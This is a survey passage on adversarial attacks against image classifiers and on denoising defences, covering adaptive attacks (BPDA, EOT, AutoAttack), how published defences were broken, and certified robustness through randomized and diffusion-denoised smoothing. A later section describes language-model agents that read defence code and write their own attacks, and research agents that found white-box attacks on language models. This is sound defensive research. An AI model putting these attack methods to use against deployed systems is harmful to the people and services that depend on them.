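One weakness of projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size. Large steps explore the permitted range but overshoot peaks in the loss, while small steps may settle on a low peak. In tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations for nearly every step size, so the number of steps was a poor measure of an attack's strength, and a paper that reported 1,000 steps of PGD could still have used a weak attack.

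The other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5 and the only other class has a logit of 0. The network gives the true class a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves each prediction the same, but the probability of the other class falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't move the image, even though the network is no more robust than before.

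Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and adds momentum. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it restarts from the best image found so far.

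They also replaced the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change the loss. The loss is positive only when the network makes a mistake. It uses the third-highest logit, so it needs at least three classes and can't be used on a classifier that only separates diseased from healthy.

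AutoAttack, which RobustBench runs, combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, one on the cross-entropy and a targeted one on the DLR loss. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and Square Attack, which changes the image by random search without using gradients. The user has no settings to tune.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% with the DLR loss. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack, and that of Wong and colleagues' network fell from 46.06% to 43.21%. Adversarial training therefore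 provided real robustness, but the conjecture that a network resistant to PGD would resist every gradient attack was too strong.

### Following the attack step by step

PGD is still a common test of robustness. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used it on two models that answer questions about pictures. Researchers have also wondered whether the path of an attack reveals anything that its final result doesn't.

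Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had PGD training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Against attacks with a budget of 0.2, the two PGD-trained networks had robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. Yet their average losses rose along similar curves during the attack and ended only 0.052 apart. Durgule concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, and that the number of steps before the first wrong prediction separates the networks better.

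The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because Durgule drew the loss curves with a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks had similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%). Similar curves are expected there, so they can't show that loss fails to reveal the large gap at 0.2.

At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained with the smaller budget and only 0.198 for the one trained with the larger budget, even though the second network was more robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who measured alignment slightly differently, found that low alignment was a symptom of collapse, but it doesn't prove on its own that a network has masked gradients.

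### Robust accuracy in 2026

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard for an L∞ budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It dated from 2024, and its adversarial training used 300 million synthetic images. Its robust accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' earlier network had reached under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was also higher.

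On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the top network listed on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%. It dated from 2023 and used 50 million synthetic images.

The runner-up on CIFAR-10 is an adversarially trained network with an extra operation added after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, but an attack adapted to the extra operation reduced this to 73.10%. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness when a network contains an unusual component. A reported accuracy above about 74% for a denoising defence on CIFAR-10 with this budget would place it ahead of every network on the leaderboard, so the result needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

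## Attacks that go through the denoiser (2017–2026)

Gu and Rigazio broke their own autoencoder in 2014 by treating it and the classifier behind it as a single network. From 2017, other researchers broke most later denoising defences the same way, usually reducing their accuracy to below 10%. Some of these defences had no usable gradient, so the attackers had to approximate one.

### One function, one gradient

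Call the denoiser g and the classifier f. The defended system turns an image x into a cleaned image z = g(x) and then computes f(z). From the outside this is just another function from images to class probabilities, f(g(x)), and an attacker can run BIM or PGD on it as on any other classifier. The gradient comes from the chain rule:

∂J/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂J/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The first factor is the classifier's gradient, which an oblivious attacker also uses, but here it is computed at the cleaned image. The second is the rate at which value j of the cleaned image changes with value i of the input. The sum runs over all values j of the cleaned image.

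Suppose an image has two pixels, the denoiser replaces both with their average, and the loss is J = 3z₁ − z₂. On the bare classifier, the best attack raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε, which raises the loss by 4ε. The denoiser cancels this perturbation because the average stays the same, so the protection would look perfect in an oblivious test. But each input pixel contributes half of both outputs, so the gradient through the denoiser is 3 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 1 for either pixel, and raising both by ε raises the loss by 2ε. The denoiser therefore halves the increase in loss, which is useful but far less protection than the oblivious test suggested.

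### Denoisers without a usable gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described three ways a defence can block this calculation. A step such as rounding has no useful derivative. A random step gives a different gradient each time. A long chain of calculations, such as an optimisation loop, can make the gradient vanish or explode on its way back to the input. They called all of these obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design.

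Guo and colleagues' reduction to 3 bits is a simple case, because it rounds each pixel value (between 0 and 1) to the nearest seventh. A value of 0.49 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. Raising it to 0.491 gives the same output, so the derivative is zero, as it is everywhere except at the rounding thresholds, where it doesn't exist. The second factor in the chain rule is therefore zero, and PGD never changes the image.

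The classifier is still vulnerable. If the attacker raises the pixel by 0.03 to 0.52, which is within the usual budget of 8/255, its rounded value rises by 0.14 to 4/7, or about 0.57. The attacker can't change the rounded value of every pixel. For example, a pixel at 0.43 can move anywhere between 0.40 and 0.46 and still round to 3/7. If pixel values are spread evenly, the attacker can push about 22% of pixels across a rounding threshold in the desired direction. Each of these pixels changes by 1/7, so the average change is 0.22 × 0.143, or about 0.031, which equals the original budget. For a classifier that is close to linear, rounding hides the gradient but doesn't weaken the attack on average.

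Athalye and colleagues' answer was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forward, but replaces it with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. A denoiser's output resembles its input, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. This gives

∇ₓJ(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z J(f(z), y), computed at z = g(x)

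In BPDA, the attacker cleans the image, finds which way the cleaned pixels should move to raise the loss, and moves the original pixels that way. Suppose the denoiser rounds a pixel at 0.49 to 3/7, and the loss rises with the rounded value. BPDA then gives a positive gradient where the true one is zero. With steps of 0.008, the pixel moves to 0.498, which still rounds to 3/7, and then to 0.506, which rounds to 4/7.

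The forward pass has to use the real defence, because the attacker needs to know what input the classifier actually receives. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both directions, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

For random defences, the attacker averages over many draws. If t₁ to tₙ are n random versions of the preprocessing, expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the gradient

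(1/n) · [∇J(f(t₁(x)), y) + … + ∇J(f(tₙ(x)), y)]

A defence might have two equally likely settings, whose loss gradients for two pixels are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). An attacker who uses a single draw moves the first pixel up or down depending on which setting was drawn. The average gradient is (1, 1), and raising both pixels by ε raises the average loss by 2ε.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had developed EOT to make attacks that still work when photographed. The iterative attacks that Kurakin and colleagues photographed often failed, but they weren't designed to be photographed. With EOT, the group computed perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet images, designing them to work under random rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, Inception v3 classified 96.4% of an image's random versions as the attackers' target class.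 The group also 3D-printed a turtle that the network classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. These perturbations had no fixed limit on their size, so the figures are not directly comparable with Kurakin and colleagues' results.

### How the early defences fell

MagNet relied on keeping its choice of autoencoder secret. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner attacked it without knowing that choice. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, different from the defender's 16, and searched for small perturbations that worked against all 32. They also set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images instead of MagNet's 0.1%, so that images that passed would probably pass the real detectors too.

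The real MagNet classified the resulting images as a randomly chosen target class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Their average L2 distance from the original images was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on an undefended network. MagNet therefore made the attacker use perturbations 37–50% larger, a real but small effect.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a denoiser that learns to make adversarial images look clean. They only had to include the denoiser in the gradient calculation, and the attack succeeded every time. The denoiser moved the adversarial images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. It also made the faint lines that the attack had drawn on the digits more pronounced.

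Athalye and colleagues ran a broader test on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' designers had argued, without mathematical proof, that their methods resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

In the same year, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* tested HGD. HGD is an ordinary network with no randomness, so the attack was unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. It produced the chosen target class every time, with a budget of only 4/255. For several preprocessing defences, the table compares the accuracy their designers reported with the accuracy under these attacks, in per cent.

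| Defence | Images | Designers' tests | Attack through the defence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' best transformations | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 | BPDA, EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 | BPDA |
| HGD | ImageNet | 75.2 | 0 | PGD |

The designers of random resizing and padding had tested it with an attack on a small set of fixed patterns, and considered attacking many more computationally impossible. Their attack overfitted to those patterns. EOT drew new patterns at each step, and its images fooled the classifier even when Athalye and colleagues required it to be wrong on all ten of ten tries.

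Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which of several brightness levels it exceeds. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to be 80% accurate against a white-box attack. Adversarial images made for another model reduced this to 67%, a sign that the white-box attack was too weak. BPDA reduced it to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network didn't improve its robustness either.

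Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with its generator's closest match, resisted attack best. Athalye and colleagues searched only among the generator's outputs and found adversarial examples there. A perfect version of the defence would pass such images to the classifier unchanged. The real Defense-GAN finds the closest match only approximately, and this error made many of the attacks fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. The remaining protection came from the inexact search, and a better search would remove it.

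Athalye and colleagues also proposed a check for weak attacks. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class. Xu and colleagues' unlimited attack on feature squeezing had succeeded on only 68% of MNIST images. By this standard, their attack was too weak to be a good test of the defence.

### How much of a perturbation must a denoiser remove?

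In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) separated the perturbation from the image and deleted parts of it without damaging the picture, an advantage denoising would never have in practice. Their classifier was a ResNet-152 that was 79% accurate on clean ImageNet images. For FGSM with a budget of 8, deleting a random half of the perturbation barely changed accuracy, and deleting 80% raised it only from 11% to 17%.

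They then split PGD perturbations into one band of coarse patterns and three bands of fine detail. With the same budget, accuracy was 2% after they deleted the coarse band and 0% after they deleted any single fine band. It reached 70% only when they deleted the coarse band and two fine bands. This is a problem for defences such as JPEG, which mostly discard fine detail and leave enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier.

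Niu and colleagues also compared complete defences on 1,000 ImageNet images. These included their own defence, ACM, which compresses coarse and fine features separately. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | 75.1 | 22.3 | 63.7 | 27.1 |
| Pixel Deflection | 74.9 | 12.9 | 51.1 | 7.1 |
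| Adversarial training | 45.4 | 43.8 | 45.3 | 44.8 |
| ACM | 70.0 | 37.3 | 65.7 | 53.7 |

These attacks appear to be oblivious. The adversarially trained network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to PGD at the largest budget, which makes sense only if the images came from an attack on a different network. PGD also reduced accuracy less than FGSM did on the images protected by JPEG and ACM, which is the usual pattern for transferred attacks. An attack that went through Pixel Deflection, which swaps random pixels for their neighbours and then denoises the result, reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of only 4.

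Niu and colleagues ran a separate adaptive test of ACM, in which its accuracy at ε = 4 was 58.7%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. They concluded that adaptive compression makes the model harder to fool, but masked gradients are a likelier explanation. During training, ACM adds noise just before a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1, and the noise pushes most of the features close to those limits. Tanh is almost flat there, so very little gradient reaches the image. The attack also produced smaller perturbations against ACM than against the adversarially trained network, as one would expect if it had stopped making progress. BPDA with a less flat replacement for tanh could check this explanation.

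### When the designers had already tried adaptive attacks

Testing had improved by 2020. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), hardly any defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences, covering a wide range of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

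Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. Many of the original evaluations had copied an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had used a loss that didn't measure the attack's success properly, so even the image with the highest loss could have been classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were always simpler than those in the original papers. The team usually ran plain gradient descent on the whole system, including the preprocessing, and added complications only when that failed.

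They also found that combining a defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding, because the attack used in training was too weak.

The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues were careful not to claim that the underlying ideas were worthless. But it was clear by this point that a defence could survive its designers' own adaptive attack and still not work.

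### Training the denoiser against the full attack

HGD learned from adversarial images made for the classifier alone, so one obvious reply is to train the denoiser on attacks that go through it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, did this with a method called JATP. Each round of training goes as follows:

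1. Attack the denoiser and classifier together, looking for the permitted perturbation that most changes the features at a layer inside the classifier.
2. Pass the attacked image through the denoiser and measure how far the result is from the clean image.
3. Pass the result through the classifier and measure the classification error, along with the change in the classifier's features.
4. Adjust the denoiser to reduce a weighted sum of these errors, leaving the classifier's weights alone.

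Zhou and colleagues placed several denoisers in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Every attack had a budget of 8/255 and full access to both the denoiser and the classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns are for a classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, and the last is for one trained by a variant called TRADES. NRP is another trained denoiser.

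| Denoiser | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack (TRADES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38 | 43.29 | 44.10 |
| APE-GAN's denoiser | 82.54 | 27.35 | 16.35 |
| HGD | 82.64 | 7.86 | 17.36 |
| NRP | 82.43 | 13.71 | 18.51 |
| JATP | 83.65 | 41.65 | 43.25 |

The older denoisers made a robust classifier much easier to attack. In one comparison, the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) between adversarial images and their originals rose from 7.51 before denoising to 18.68 after it. The classifier had learned to withstand perturbations up to a certain size, and the attacker used the denoiser to produce larger ones.

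JATP repaired nearly all of this damage, but accuracy under attack was still slightly lower than with no denoiser. Training that also updated the classifier's weights produced a denoiser that did slightly better when used with other classifiers. With Mądry and colleagues' method, accuracy under PGD was then 43.89%, only 0.6 points higher than with no denoiser. Training against the full attack can stop a denoiser from doing harm, but in these experiments almost all the robustness came from the classifier's own adversarial training.

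### Randomness as a defence

A random preprocessor can still increase the computation an attack needs. The random error in an EOT gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many draws. An attack with 100 steps and 30 draws per step needs 3,000 gradients for each image. Athalye and colleagues didn't count this extra computation as robustness, so they didn't consider a defence that takes ten seconds to break more robust than one that takes a second if both fail equally often.

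Randomness can also lead attackers to overstate their success. If a defence gives the right answer nine times in ten, an attacker who tests an image only once may mistake a chance error for a successful attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020) treats the average of the classifier's outputs over all random draws as the real defended classifier, and argues that an attacker must use enough draws to estimate this average accurately before declaring success. Researchers had typically used about 10 to 30. The requirement is fair, and it applies to any defender who can run the preprocessing many times for each image.

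Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, proposed choosing at random from several defences at test time, with no defence as one of the options. With their denoising autoencoder, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 87.80% accurate when Carlini and Wagner's attack targeted the classifier alone, and 7.35% accurate when it targeted both. The images from the second attack hardly affected the same classifier without the autoencoder, which was 89.83% accurate on them. An attacker who prepares for the wrong option will therefore usually fail.

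The attack Mahfuz and colleagues used exaggerates this advantage, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that fools one particular system, and that perturbation is unlikely to fool another. They also ran PGD against all five of their options at once on pictures of clothing, and accuracy stayed between 71% and 84%. However, the L2 budget was only 0.25, so small that even a direct attack on the undefended classifier left it 56% accurate. MagNet also chose at random from a secret collection, and it failed against an attacker who trained a separate collection and required a small margin of confidence. An attacker who knows all five options can do even better by averaging over those five.

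### Attackers who cannot see the preprocessor

*Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) responded to the work on obfuscated gradients by proposing to hide the preprocessing layer from attackers with obfuscated logic and a secret key. It describes approximating the hidden function as "close to impossible" and suggests that future attacks should not backpropagate through that layer. A secret key is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle, because the defender can replace it. But the suggested rule excludes the attacks that had broken similar defences, so resisting the remaining attacks is weak evidence of security.

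An attacker may be able to guess the preprocessing anyway. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which deals with files instead of images, points out that the number of common preprocessing steps is limited and that attackers can often estimate which ones a system uses. It proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before passing it to the model. For an image service, the usual steps would be resizing, cropping and compression, and an attacker could include a range of them in EOT.

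Other attacks don't require knowledge of the preprocessing. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the system's final answers. It starts with a heavily altered image that the system misclassifies, then gradually makes it more like the original, checking that it is still misclassified. Each answer comes from the complete system, so the attack automatically accounts for any hidden denoiser.

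A hidden preprocessor can slow such an attack. With 3-bit rounding, many small trial changes leave the classifier's input unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing from those queries. Keeping the preprocessor secret and strictly limiting queries may therefore give an online service some practical protection. That protection ends once someone obtains a copy of the software, which anyone can do when the model runs on a phone or in a camera.

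### Automating the attack

All these attacks took expert work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defences they attacked.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, replied that most adaptive attacks combine the same few parts. Their program, A³, first tries to make the network easier to attack by applying BPDA at each possible place and removing layers. It then searches over attack algorithms, loss functions and settings. To save time, it tries many combinations on a few images and tests the best quarter on more. After finding a good attack, it looks for another that works on the images where the first failed.

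A³ found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and about as many or slightly more on the other 14. Yao and colleagues had automated the trial and error, but not the invention of new attacks, which they thought fully automated methods could not yet do.

Language models allowed a more general approach, in which an agent reads the defence's code and writes its own attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test this ability. They started from 612,495 research papers and kept 51 working implementations of published defences, discarding the many whose code they couldn't get to run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have much cleaner code. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these altered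 images is less than half its clean accuracy.

The agent worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the study, it got 31 of the 51 published defences to process an image correctly. It obtained gradients for 22, ran a successful FGSM attack on 13 and ran a successful iterative attack on 11, or 21% of the total.

Some failures had mundane causes. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. But many failures came at the stage where a human expert would use BPDA. In one case the model replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that added up the input pixels, which runs without an error but gives no useful direction for an attack.

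Attacking a defence cost about $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. In the conference version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the course exercises, while all the agents together broke 37% and 87%. Not every success proves that the original defence was weak, since the benchmark used simplified versions of some defences or ran them with poor settings. For some defences, a published attack might also have been in the models' training data, although giving them the attack paper didn't help much.

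The 37% figure dates from July 2025 and probably understates what agents can do at the end of 2026. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that a system of research agents had discovered white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents proposed an attack, measured its success and tried to improve it. The new attacks also worked on other models and tasks. Attacks on language models search over text, so this result doesn't directly measure how well agents can break image denoisers. But an image attack has an equally clear score to improve, and the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks too strong. The designers of a new denoiser can have an agent attack it before they publish, though a failed attack won't prove the defence secure.

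## Denoisers with a mathematical guarantee (2019–2026)

Randomised smoothing can prove that a defence works, which a failed attack cannot. The defender adds strong random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no perturbation below a certain L2 length can change the winner. A denoiser helps because it can remove the defender's noise from each copy before classification.

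### Voting under noise

Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomized smoothing in 2018 with a rather loose guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the best possible guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method works with any classifier f. It adds to each pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to choose for the noisy image.

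Let p be the probability that f chooses this majority class. Then g returns the same class for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A bare majority gives a certified radius R of about 0, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. If p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that all the remaining votes go to one other class. If they are spread over several classes, a longer version gives a larger radius.

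### Why the guarantee covers every attack

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images from x to x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much.

To find the largest possible change, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that gives the majority class with probability p around x, and looked for the one that this perturbation would hurt most. In the two-class case, its boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, and the attacker is moving straight towards it. Only the noise along the direction of δ then matters. The boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for the majority class to have probability p. Once the attacker has moved the image by ‖δ‖₂, that probability is

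Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the majority from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.5 can reduce it to 61%. The guarantee ends at length 0.64, where the majority can fall to 50%.

The real classifier can't do worse than this, whatever its weights. The argument doesn't depend on gradients or the attacker's knowledge, so it covers BPDA, EOT and attacks not yet invented. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't justify a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond R.

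The guarantee is only that the prediction stays the same, but the prediction may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with R at least r.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it separately for each image:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
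2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, use it as p to calculate R. Otherwise, abstain.

For example, if 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.89, and with σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.61. The number of copies also limits the radius, because the bound stays below 1 even if all of them agree. R can't exceed about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies or 3.8σ with 100,000, so a large radius requires strong noise. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses this procedure, with 10,000 copies.

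A system that only predicts a class, without certifying a radius, needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was 65% accurate, but it abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can often make such a system abstain by using a perturbation slightly shorter than R that brings the vote close to a tie, even though the guarantee still holds.

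### Putting a denoiser in front

Smoothing needs noise far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. The result looks nothing like the clean photographs on which an ordinary classifier is trained. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed such a classifier for CIFAR-10, and it labelled only 10% of clean images correctly, no better than guessing.

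Cohen and colleagues had solved this by training the classifier on noisy images. Salman and colleagues left the classifier alone and put a trained denoiser in front of it. For each noisy copy, the system computes

f(x + noise) = classifier(denoiser(x + noise))

The guarantee holds for any f, including this combination, so it needs no new proof. The denoiser has to remove Gaussian noise, which the defender chooses, whereas earlier denoisers such as HGD had to remove a perturbation that the attacker could tailor to the denoiser. If it removes the noise poorly, p falls and the certified radius shrinks, but the guarantee remains valid.

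Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to minimise the squared pixel differences from the clean image. They trained others to minimise a cross-entropy loss that compares the classifier's prediction for the denoised image with its label for the clean image. The cross-entropy loss gave higher certified accuracy, although it left strange artefacts in the images. Liao and colleagues had found the same with HGD.

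At a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 7% without a denoiser to 56% with one, close to the 59% for a classifier trained on noise. A denoiser trained using other classifiers, the only option if the defender can't see inside the model, gave 45%. Salman and colleagues used this second approach on image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and certified accuracy rose for all four. They tested only 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each. With so few copies, the largest radius they could certify at 99.9% confidence and their σ of 0.25 was about 0.38.

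### One step of a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting with pure noise and removing it gradually. It is trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths from real images. Denoised smoothing needs a denoiser that can do this, so Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a publicly available diffusion model with a publicly available classifier, without training either, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

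The only complication is that diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise. At timestep t, the model expects √αₜ · x plus noise with variance 1 − αₜ, where αₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. For each noisy copy, the defence works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the timestep at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ². For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, αₜ is 0.8.
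3. Multiply the noisy image by √αₜ, so that it matches what the model saw in training.
4. Run the model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
5. Classify this estimate.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with the same system's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 29 (57) |
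| Salman and colleagues | 33 (60) | 14 (38) | 6 (38) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 38.1 (77.1) |

Part of the improvement came from a stronger classifier, which was trained on more data and was 88.6% accurate on images without noise. But the diffusion model was also a better denoiser. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier was 60.1% accurate on images cleaned by a denoiser trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% accurate on images cleaned by one trained on the full range of noise levels.

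Running the diffusion model once also worked better than the usual gradual process. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. The gradual process adds fresh noise at every step and tends to add sharp details that were not in the original, which can change what the picture shows. Much of the problem seems to come from the fresh noise. A multi-step method without it raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for every noisy copy.

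### Lost accuracy and computing time

Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system was 82.8% accurate on clean images but could certify none at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, it certified 13.1% of images at a radius of 3, but clean accuracy fell to 60.0%. Published tables usually give the best result at each radius across several values of σ, so no single system achieves all the figures in a table row.

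*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addressed this by choosing σ separately for each image. Because an attacker could try to change that choice, the method smooths and certifies it too. The final radius is the smaller of the certified radii for the choice of σ and for the classification. This gave one system useful certified accuracy at both small and large radii, though its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 70.5%.

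Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies a second on a data-centre GPU, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take one GPU two weeks. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues timed one multi-step diffusion method at 52 minutes for a single ImageNet image. They trained one network to serve as both denoiser and classifier, which cut computation by an average factor of 85 compared with earlier diffusion methods and still raised certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification nearly ten times faster by treating the network as linear near each image.

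### The best certified results

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the classifier that follows the diffusion model. They noticed that the diffusion model sometimes misjudges the noise and returns a picture unlike any the classifier has seen. To find the worst cases, they drew random noise and changed it with a gradient step that raised the classifier's loss after denoising. They then trained the classifier on the denoised pictures. This is adversarial training with FGSM, except that the attack changes the defender's noise.

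On ImageNet, the method reached a certified accuracy of 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. These are very high figures, but they come from only 100 test images, so the first two have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, are more mixed:

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
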